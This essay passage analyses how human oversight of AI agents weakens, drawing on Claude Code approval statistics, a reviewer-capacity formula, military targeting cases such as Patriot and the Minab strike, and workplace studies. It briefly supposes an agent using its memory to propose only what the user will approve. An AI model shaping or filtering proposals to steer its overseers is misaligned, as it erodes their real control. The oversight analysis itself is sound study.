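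These figures can be read in two ways. One is that people give up control as they get used to the agent, since the share of sessions in which nobody approves individual actions at least doubles. Anthropic favours the other, that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they keep real authority but exercise it differently. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, provided they can intervene when it matters.

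The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for Anthropic's reading than it seems. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once the same user switches to automatic approval, they have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action. Some of the increase may therefore be interruptions that replace refusals.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. That figure could mean that they watched closely and found little wrong, or that they were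 away from the screen most of the time.

The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much probably differed from occasional users from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users began with manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

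Anthropic also released new models and improved the product during the period. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study is good evidence that more experienced users supervise an agent differently, but it can't show how much any one person's supervision would change if the agent stayed the same.

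In Anthropic's later figures, users approve 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This fits the idea that people save their attention for the decisions that matter most. Aghion and Tirole's formula would also predict it, because a plan settles many later steps and there is more to gain by checking it. But a 97% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests, since most commands are routine and perhaps only 3% deserved to be refused. Someone may also reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way.

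A low rejection rate could even be a sign that the user is in control. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail. An agent could produce the same effect if its memory or standing instructions record what the user has refused before. It would then propose fewer things the user dislikes, so the user would reject less.

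Giving people a request they ought to refuse is a better test of whether they read what they approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

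The decline is consistent with approval becoming a habit. But roughly five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so a habit formed during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have arrived with the habit, and others may not have understood the command. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers guarding their own code might well do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated alternative that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the approvals don't look like the sensible deference that Aghion and Tirole describe, because the danger was visible in the request itself.

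On 14 August 2026, that alternative, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had already set a different one. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. People who join one of these plans and keep the default settings therefore don't routinely approve individual commands, although they may never have decided to give that up.

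The new arrangement may well be safer. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode was still optional then, and people may have chosen it for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

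## How speed and volume limit what people can check

A superior can usually keep up with proposals written by people, because writing them takes time. An AI agent can produce proposals much faster, so even someone who intends to read every one may run out of time. In the scenario by Richard and colleagues, where an agent proposes transfers of military units, each officer's load no longer depends on how many recommendations the staff can handle but on how fast the agent produces them. The agent proposes most when units change status most often, so officers have the least time per proposal during heavy fighting.

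Suppose one of these officers needs 3 minutes to check a proposal properly, and so can check 20 an hour. Of the agent's proposals, 5% are wrong, and a proper check catches 80% of those. The officer approves the rest unread when there are more than 20. Then:

Errors getting through per hour = e × (V − c × K)

On average, e × (V − cK) errors get through each hour, where V is the number of proposals per hour, K is the number the officer checks, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that a check catches. Suppose the officer can check 20 proposals an hour, 5% of proposals are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. At 20 proposals an hour, 0.05 × (20 − 16), or 0.2, errors get through per hour, which is one every five hours. At 60 an hour, the figure is 0.05 × (60 − 16), or 2.2. Tripling the volume lets through eleven times as many errors, although the agent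 is as accurate as before and the officer just as careful. Each of the first 20 proposals adds 0.01 errors on average, while each one after that adds 0.05 because the officer doesn't check it.

A more accurate agent could bring errors back to 0.2 an hour at the higher volume, but only if its error rate fell to about 0.45%, an eleventh of its current rate.

### More reviewers, fewer checks or a slower agent

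The headquarters has several other ways to respond to 60 proposals an hour:

| Response | Checks per hour | Errors getting through per hour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer checks 20 at random | 20 | 2.2 | Most proposals go unread |
| Two officers | 40 | 1.4 | One extra officer |
| Three officers | 60 | 0.6 | Two extra officers |
| One officer checks the riskiest 20 | 20 | 1.1 | Someone must know which are risky |
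| The agent may make only 20 proposals | 20 | 0.2 | 40 fewer proposals an hour |

The figures for extra officers apply only if the officers can divide the proposals and work separately. That may not hold for transfers, since two officers could each approve a move that is sensible on its own, and the two moves together could leave a road unguarded. Any time the officers spent coordinating would leave less of the 3 minutes for checking.

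Random sampling stops no more errors than checking the first 20 proposals to arrive, but it does show how accurate the agent is. In an eight-hour shift, the officer would find about 6 errors among the 160 proposals checked. If the agent's error rate doubled, the officer would find about 13 and probably notice the change within a shift or two. By the end of the first shift, though, about 35 bad transfers would have gone ahead.

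The figure of 1.1 errors for the riskiest proposals is correct only if those 20 contain 80% of the errors. A rule such as "check anything that moves a unit away from the main force" might capture that share. Asking the agent to rank its own proposals by risk is less promising, because whatever led it to make an error may also lead it to rate the proposal as safe.

The officer could also spend one minute on each of the 60 proposals. This would catch more errors than checking a third of them properly, as long as the quicker check catches more than about 27% of errors. It probably would for obvious mistakes, but it may catch almost none of the mistakes that only show up when the officer opens another file.

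Slowing the agent gives the best figure in the table, but 38 of the 40 proposals it withholds each hour would have been right. Queuing them works only for short bursts. After three hours, 120 proposals would be waiting. Checking them would take six hours, and many of the units would have moved by then.

### How many systems one person can supervise

An officer may also have to watch several agents at once. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can supervise:

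Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it before it can be left alone again. If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise five such agents. A more capable agent has a longer neglect time, so this calculation appears to justify giving each person more agents to supervise.

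But the estimate assumes that the machines need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one must wait, and the supervisor also needs time to notice a problem and work out what happened. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), who studied people controlling several uncrewed aircraft, added these delays to the estimate and got lower numbers. Agents working on the same operation are especially likely to need help at the same time, because one surprise, such as a failed data link, affects all of them.

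In the studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues review, the time available to intervene is consistently among the best predictors of how well people take over, and it often matters more than experience. Assigning an experienced supervisor is therefore a poor substitute for allowing a few more minutes. People who have only been monitoring a system notice failures later and must work out what it was doing before they can take over.

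*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. As machines took over more of a task, people performed better in routine conditions and generally had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. The systems in these experiments were much simpler than today's agents, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

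They also suggest that the catch rate would fall below 80%. Suppose the agent improves until only 2% of its proposals are wrong, and the officer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 40% of them. At 20 proposals an hour, an average of 0.24 errors an hour get through, slightly more than before the improvement. The other 19 or so proposals are still fine and most of the officer's day goes more smoothly, so the loss is hard to notice.

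Checking can take much longer than 3 minutes when a bad proposal looks good. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan. The plan seemed sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes of play to see the flaw. Even then, one of them objected that the machine had said it was okay. A headquarters that budgets 3 minutes per check would have approved this plan. However, Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and a team without Donovan might have been just as slow to find a flaw in its own plan.

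### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system uses radar and software to track objects in the air and classify them as friendly or hostile. Its crews had very little time to check these automated judgements. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

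The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had fully trained the crew, but mostly to recognise generic threats, and they had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

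In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance across the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving crews more involvement and control. The crews had formal authority to hold fire, but their job had become monitoring the system, and they had neither the time nor the information to do much else.

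Volume also mattered, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The task force reasoned that with about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. An error rate that looks negligible in a trial with a few hundred aircraft can therefore still cause deaths in a war.

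A crew under pressure can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

### The Air Force's experiments with planning tools

A Patriot crew has to judge one object at a time, whereas newer tools give officers many plans to choose from. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, on how software could help people plan air operations. Its research laboratory's human-performance wing was one of the partners, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Nearly all the published results come from Air Force staff and military officers:

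- DASH 1, June: average decision time fell sevenfold, the Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost said in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.
- DASH 2, August: machines produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.
- DASH 3, September: AI systems generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures come from the Air Force's account in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

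Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team behind the experiments, as saying that machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a two-star general who put the figure at about 400 times for what appears to be the same experiment. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the work.

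Ohlund also said that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. At 3 minutes each, checking them all would take over 300 hours. Nobody would do that, because the software ranked the solutions, and an officer could check the top one for each problem in an hour. Real authority would then pass to the software, because it would filter what the officer checked, as with the restaurant's forty possible orders.

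The DASH 3 figures compare the best machine with typical people, which favors the machine. If they held up in combat, an officer with no time to check would do better to approve the best system's plan unread than to write one. But some of the plans in DASH 2 would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said that a person would have to check plans' viability for the foreseeable future. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the DASH 3 results with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors, the kind a quick check is most likely to miss. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that a follow-on experiment in 2026 also found faster decisions.

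Viability is also a limited standard, because a plan with enough fuel, the right weapons and a safe route may still send the aircraft to the wrong building.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for choosing targets and coordinating operations. It combines more than 150 data sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance. It is unclear whether Maven as a whole counts as an agent, but it raises the same problem of volume.

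*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting work of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of those 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. The decisions included rejecting targets, which can be quick.

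Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had prepared the list in advance and many people worked on it, so the strike rate does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. But officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

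The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the attack, went from ten people to one. In the formula, V rose while K fell, at least for this kind of check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to make sure a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

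On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though counts differ slightly. Commercial satellite images show that the school had been walled off from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base since about 2017. The school also had a public website. UN investigators attributed the strike to the United States, found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and saw reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

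Why the military chose the building is less certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who would not give their names, told reporters that:

- the intelligence was outdated, and still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility
- an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database
- some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information
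- nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site

Several outlets have repeated this account, but much of the detail comes from Bloomberg, so the repetition adds little confirmation. The claim that the intelligence was outdated is the best supported of the four, because CNN had separately reported in March that preliminary findings pointed to it. O'Connor also mentions reports of ignored warnings. If the warning was the analyst's note, "ignored" may be too strong, since the people choosing targets may never have seen it.

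The claim about over-reliance on AI is harder to assess. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that nothing in the available coverage establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had given Maven old data. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because staff can rely on software for a check that its maker never promised. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

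The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November 2026. In October, its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release the report.

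If the officials are right, lack of time is only part of the explanation. An officer who spent 3 or 30 minutes comparing the proposed target with the main database would have found that they agreed. The catch rate of such a check is close to zero for this kind of error, however long the check takes. The formula's c is an average, which hides such cases. Recent satellite images or a search for the school's website would have been a better check. The civilian-harm team might have done this, since mapping the civilian surroundings was part of its work, but the Los Angeles Times notes that it is unclear whether the team's review would have been enough.

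### When a late decision costs more than a wrong one

Slowing down to check can also get people killed. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, argued in March that AI tools help leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of Air Force special operations credits one such tool with saving aircraft in the Iran war. His claim is plausible, though it is hard to know how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

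Speed can also worsen the decisions people still make themselves. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that shorter decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand an agent's reasoning. They may then accept bad advice or reject good advice. He suspects that inexperienced commanders will defer more. If he is right, a headquarters that uses a fast agent to make up for a shortage of experienced officers will rely on officers who are less likely to question it.

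The earlier example gives a rough way to weigh the two risks. Limiting the agent to 20 proposals an hour withholds 40 that nobody would have read, of which 38 are good and 2 are bad. The limit is therefore worthwhile if one bad proposal does more harm than 19 good ones do good. This is almost certainly the case for an attack on a building that may be full of children, but it may well not be for routine moves of supplies, so the headquarters should let the agent propose those without a limit.

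The balance also depends on how long the chance to act lasts. A crew facing an incoming missile has about a minute, and waiting longer amounts to deciding not to fire. The school in Minab was a fixed building that had been on the site for years. According to officials, the Pentagon wanted its first strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That was a reason to hit many targets at once, but a much weaker reason to rush the checks on a fixed building, unless the attack could not be postponed.

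## How an agent changes who communicates with whom

The analyst's reported warning about the Minab site could have reached the staff preparing the target list through a phone call, if either side had had a reason to call. Colleagues often learn things from each other that neither planned to ask about or mention. An AI agent can remove the reason to call, and the restaurant shows three ways this happens.

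People may ask the agent instead of a colleague. For example, a new waiter who wants to know whether the fish stew contains shellfish can type the question into a tablet instead of asking the cook. The waiter gets an answer sooner and the cook can keep cooking, but the cook no longer learns that four tables have asked about shellfish that night.

The agent may also relay messages between people. For example, a bar manager might tell it that Friday's party of twenty will probably arrive at eight instead of seven, and the agent adds "party of 20, 8 pm" to the kitchen's plan. The bar's message still reaches the kitchen, but the kitchen doesn't learn that the new time is uncertain.

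The agent may instead take over the coordination. The head chef, the bar manager and the floor manager used to spend half an hour every Thursday planning the weekend. Now each sends a plan to the agent, which combines the plans into a schedule, so the three managers no longer need to talk.

Information can pass through several summaries. In two of the scenarios by Richard and colleagues, agents at different levels of command, or from different allied nations, exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. If each summary keeps 80% of the caveats in the previous version, only about half survive three summaries (0.8³ = 0.51). People also drop caveats when they pass information on, but Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents tend to treat a compressed summary as authoritative. Liu also argues that groups of agents often do better with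 a shared record they can inspect than with a chain of handovers. This evidence comes from simulated tasks and recorded runs of AI agents, so it doesn't show how people treat the summaries they receive.

### Staff conversations as checks

An agent that takes over coordination can combine plans that conflict, as a planning scenario by Richard and colleagues illustrates. A commander gives the agent a campaign objective. The agent delegates supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents, called subagents, and merges their results into complete courses of action. Each subagent's plan can be sound by itself, but the three may make conflicting assumptions about where friendly forces will be at a given time. Testing each subagent separately can't reveal this conflict, because it arises only when the plans are combined.

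Suppose a battalion will leave a river crossing at 8 am. The strike plan places it ten kilometres further east by 10 am. The supply plan schedules a fuel delivery to the crossing at noon, and the reconnaissance plan covers the road that the battalion used yesterday. Each plan would work if its assumption about the battalion's location were true, but together they leave the battalion short of fuel, with nobody watching the road ahead.

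In a human staff, the supply officer would probably have called the operations officer to ask where to send the fuel, and learned that the battalion was leaving. The call would have caught the conflict, although its purpose was only to get a location. Few procedures would list such a call as a check, so when the agent makes it unnecessary, nobody may think to replace it. The officers in the A2C2 experiments who preferred the traditional structure defended its need for coordination on similar grounds.

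To estimate roughly how much protection such calls could provide, suppose the supply officer would have spoken to both other planners, and each conversation had a 60% chance of exposing the conflict. If the chances are independent, at least one conversation would expose it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Without the conversations, that protection is lost until someone adds another check.

The agent could make each subagent list where it assumes every unit will be at each hour, and compare the lists before merging the plans. This would probably catch conflicts over positions better than phone calls would. It would not catch an assumption that no subagent writes down, for example that the bridge at the crossing can bear fuel trucks. An officer who drove over the bridge last week might mention in passing whether it can.

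In the scenario Richard and colleagues describe, the checking built into staff exchanges is gone, but a headquarters could keep a short meeting in which officers compare assumptions before the commander chooses a plan. Human staffs also produce plans that don't fit together, and it is unclear how often they do so compared with agents.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Software engineers have had agents for longer than most office workers, and some of them now talk to colleagues less. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). A prominent theme in the interviews was that people now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. The survey form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions about matters such as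 productivity and delegation, but none about how often people ask colleagues for help.

One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude, but also reported asking far more questions than before, so they may not be asking colleagues any less. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50, with 80% going to Claude, still asks colleagues 10. Another employee, however, said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, though they still went to colleagues for the crucial remaining 20%. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams collaborated.

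Colleagues can reinforce the change by redirecting questions to the agent. One employee disliked that "have you asked Claude?" had become a common response. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. If so, the senior engineer loses the most, because he or she hears less about what junior staff are struggling with.

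Anthropic interviewed its own employees about its own product, taking the first 53 who responded. They probably played down the drawbacks because they were talking to their employer, so their regrets about lost contact deserve some weight. But the study has no comparison group and no count of the questions people asked.

An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble suggests one reason people might need colleagues less. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on product problems alone or with a partner, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Because the researchers decided who worked alone, the experiment can't show whether people with AI would stop looking for partners. Managers might make that choice for them if they see the result as a reason to make teams smaller.

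### Email and meetings with Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which recorded what people did instead of asking them. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for up to 24 weeks each, between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can summarise email threads and meetings and draft text. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

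The table gives weekly averages. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Before | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Emails read | 157.5 | −7.3 | −21.4 |
| Email threads replied to | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Hours in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Workers spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations, so they were still answering their colleagues. They opened fewer individual messages, which Dillon and colleagues consider unsurprising if Copilot was summarising them. Workers therefore probably read some of what their colleagues wrote only as a summary. The researchers could not see the messages' content, so they can't say what the summaries left out or how much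 of each reply Copilot drafted.

Receiving Copilot increased meeting time by an estimated five minutes a week, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to ten minutes. A large change in the average is therefore unlikely, but meeting time could have risen at some firms and fallen at others. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by some of the same researchers, found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant rises. With about 60 firms and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce around three significant results, split about evenly between rises and falls. The finding is therefore evidence that firms really differed only if well over three had significant changes.

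### More connections at a technology firm

Contact between colleagues rose in a smaller experiment at a European technology services firm. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams. Some received an AI assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, meaning they had more connections to colleagues.

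HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, which summarises the experiment, reports that employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration connections on average, compared with 1.1 for the others. They also gained 5.2 knowledge-sharing connections, compared with 0.8. They approached more colleagues, and more colleagues approached them. These figures count contacts, whereas the interaction measure in ELICIT counts pieces of information exchanged.

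It is unclear whether the researchers randomised people or teams. The revised version of the paper describes randomly assigning members of 42 teams, but another version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, describes assigning the teams themselves. If the researchers assigned whole teams, the experiment compares 42 teams rather than 316 people. Teammates share managers, projects and busy periods, so a few unusually sociable teams could account for much of the difference.

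If the researchers assigned the assistant to individual employees, those with and without it worked side by side, and each new connection between them would count for both groups, making the assistant's effect look smaller than it was. The effect could also look larger if employees with the assistant drew attention away from teammates without it.

The assistant also came with training sessions and visible support from management, according to HCL Review. Training brings people together regardless of the tool. In the Copilot experiment, attendance at large meetings rose mainly in the first month, which Dillon and colleagues attribute to training in the new tool. Staff who have heard that an assistant will improve collaboration may also report more of it. This could have skewed the results if the researchers measured the networks by survey, as HCL Review's mention of a survey response rate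 above 95% suggests.

People can collaborate more without doing less work alone. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who used AI to help them write with similar researchers who did not. The comparison suggests that using AI increased researchers' number of distinct co-authors by about 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, and their number of single-authored papers by about 13% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. However, the researchers chose whether to use AI, so those who adopted it may already have been planning to publish more, both alone and with others.

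### A software pilot in a three-person crew

The earlier laboratory evidence shows in more detail how an agent changes the way its human partners communicate. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, summarise three experiments in which crews of three, communicating by text chat, photographed targets from a simulated drone. For each target, the navigator told the pilot where to fly, the pilot and the photographer agreed on height and speed, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good. The researchers distinguished pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it).

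One experiment compared 30 crews. Ten had a software agent as pilot, ten had an untrained human, and ten had a trained member of the research team who followed a script for prompting the others at the right moments. Crews with a human pilot volunteered information more often than they asked for it. Crews with the software pilot asked more often than they volunteered, and did less of both than the all-human crews. Across the experiment, crews that volunteered more information tended to perform better and to cope better with unexpected problems.

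The agent was good at the pilot's own job. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, report that it scored 889 across 120 test runs with simple software partners. Human pilots in the experiment averaged 767, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the partners were different. But with human partners, the agent's crews performed no better overall than crews with an untrained human pilot, and they were less efficient at photographing each target. These results fit the researchers' prediction that the agent would do better independently than in a team.

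Demir and colleagues explain that the software could communicate what it needed but did not recognise in time what the other two needed. They also argue that one member's habits spread to the rest of the crew. The crews with the trained pilot performed best, which suggests that a good partner can improve how the other two communicate, just as a passive one can make it worse.

In another experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent. Ten other crews knew their pilot was a person. The crews that believed they had a synthetic pilot planned less and photographed targets less efficiently, although they gave the pilot more suggestions. They also reported a lower workload and liked their pilot more, so the problem would not have shown up in a satisfaction survey.

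No crew had a software pilot, so this is close to a test of how communication changes while the technology stays the same. But the crews differed in more than belief, because those who knew that their pilot was human had also met that person beforehand, while the others never saw theirs. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes a fairer comparison, in which researchers told some crews that their third member was a person in another location and others that it was a synthetic agent. Preliminary observations suggested that crews ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it more tersely.

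Communication can also improve with practice. In the third experiment, 20 crews flew ten missions with a researcher who imitated the limited software pilot. Over the missions, the crews sent more information without being asked, requested less and performed better. The experiment had no crews with an ordinary human pilot, so it can't separate learning to work with an agent from learning the task.

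The participants were students, and the comparisons involved only ten crews of each kind. The software also sometimes malfunctioned when it received an ambiguous message, which should be much less of a problem with today's AI models because they handle language far better. The effect of believing that a partner is a machine doesn't depend on the software's language ability, though that effect may have changed as people have become used to AI.

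### Why contact rises in some settings and falls in others

The assistants in the office experiments mainly answered requests, summarised and drafted. None of these experiments measured what happens when an agent takes over coordinating a staff, as in the planning scenario. The experiments can help explain why people contact each other more or less, but not how many mistakes people's conversations would have caught.

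One proposed explanation is that AI frees time, which people then spend with colleagues. But in the Copilot experiment, regular users gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour, and their time in scheduled meetings hardly changed. This is evidence that the explanation is incomplete, although users may have spent some of those hours talking in person or on unscheduled calls, which the meeting figures exclude.

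Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why Copilot changed email but not meetings. Perhaps it made some meetings shorter but also made meetings more useful, so people held more of them and the two effects cancelled out. Or perhaps people can change how they handle email by themselves, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because they found no change in the time spent in recurring meetings, where they would have expected signs of the first.

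They also tested this explanation by comparing workers who had more close coworkers with Copilot to workers who had fewer. If the need for colleagues to agree was keeping meetings from changing, meetings should have changed more in the first group, but the study found no such difference. Even in that group, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

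Büchsenschuss and colleagues propose that the technology firm's assistant frees time and makes employees more valuable to consult. The other version of the paper proposes that the assistant makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator, and doesn't mention freed time. The main results are the same in both versions, so the results give little reason to prefer either explanation.

The difference between roles is better evidence. Technical support specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than sales generalists did, while the generalists gained more in the number of projects they handled. The assistant may have made experts more worth asking, but a simpler explanation could also be that sales staff took on more projects and so had more questions for technical support.

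Some of the new contact may have been about the assistant itself. In interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers described showing colleagues new AI tools and discussing their uses in weekly meetings. One regularly checked her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who did not use AI much. Such conversations could create connections within three months, but many of those connections would presumably fade once the tool was familiar. The experiment at the technology firm was too short to show whether this happened.

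Access to company knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the technology firm and the Copilot experiment, because Copilot could also search a firm's emails, chats and documents. The number of colleagues with the tool may matter more. The median worker in the Copilot experiment had only one close coworker with access, whereas whole teams at the technology firm may have received the assistant and changed their habits together. This explanation is stronger if the researchers randomised teams rather than individuals. But shared access can't be enough by itself, because Claude was widely used at Anthropic, and staff there mostly reported either the same amount of contact with colleagues or less.

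## How an agent changes who knows what

When a waiter asks the cook about the fish stew, the waiter learns whether it contains shellfish and also that the cook is the person to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system in which members of a group remember different things and keep track of who remembers what. For example, one of the restaurant's waiters keeps a notebook of the regular guests' allergies, and the other 16 staff only need to know who has it.

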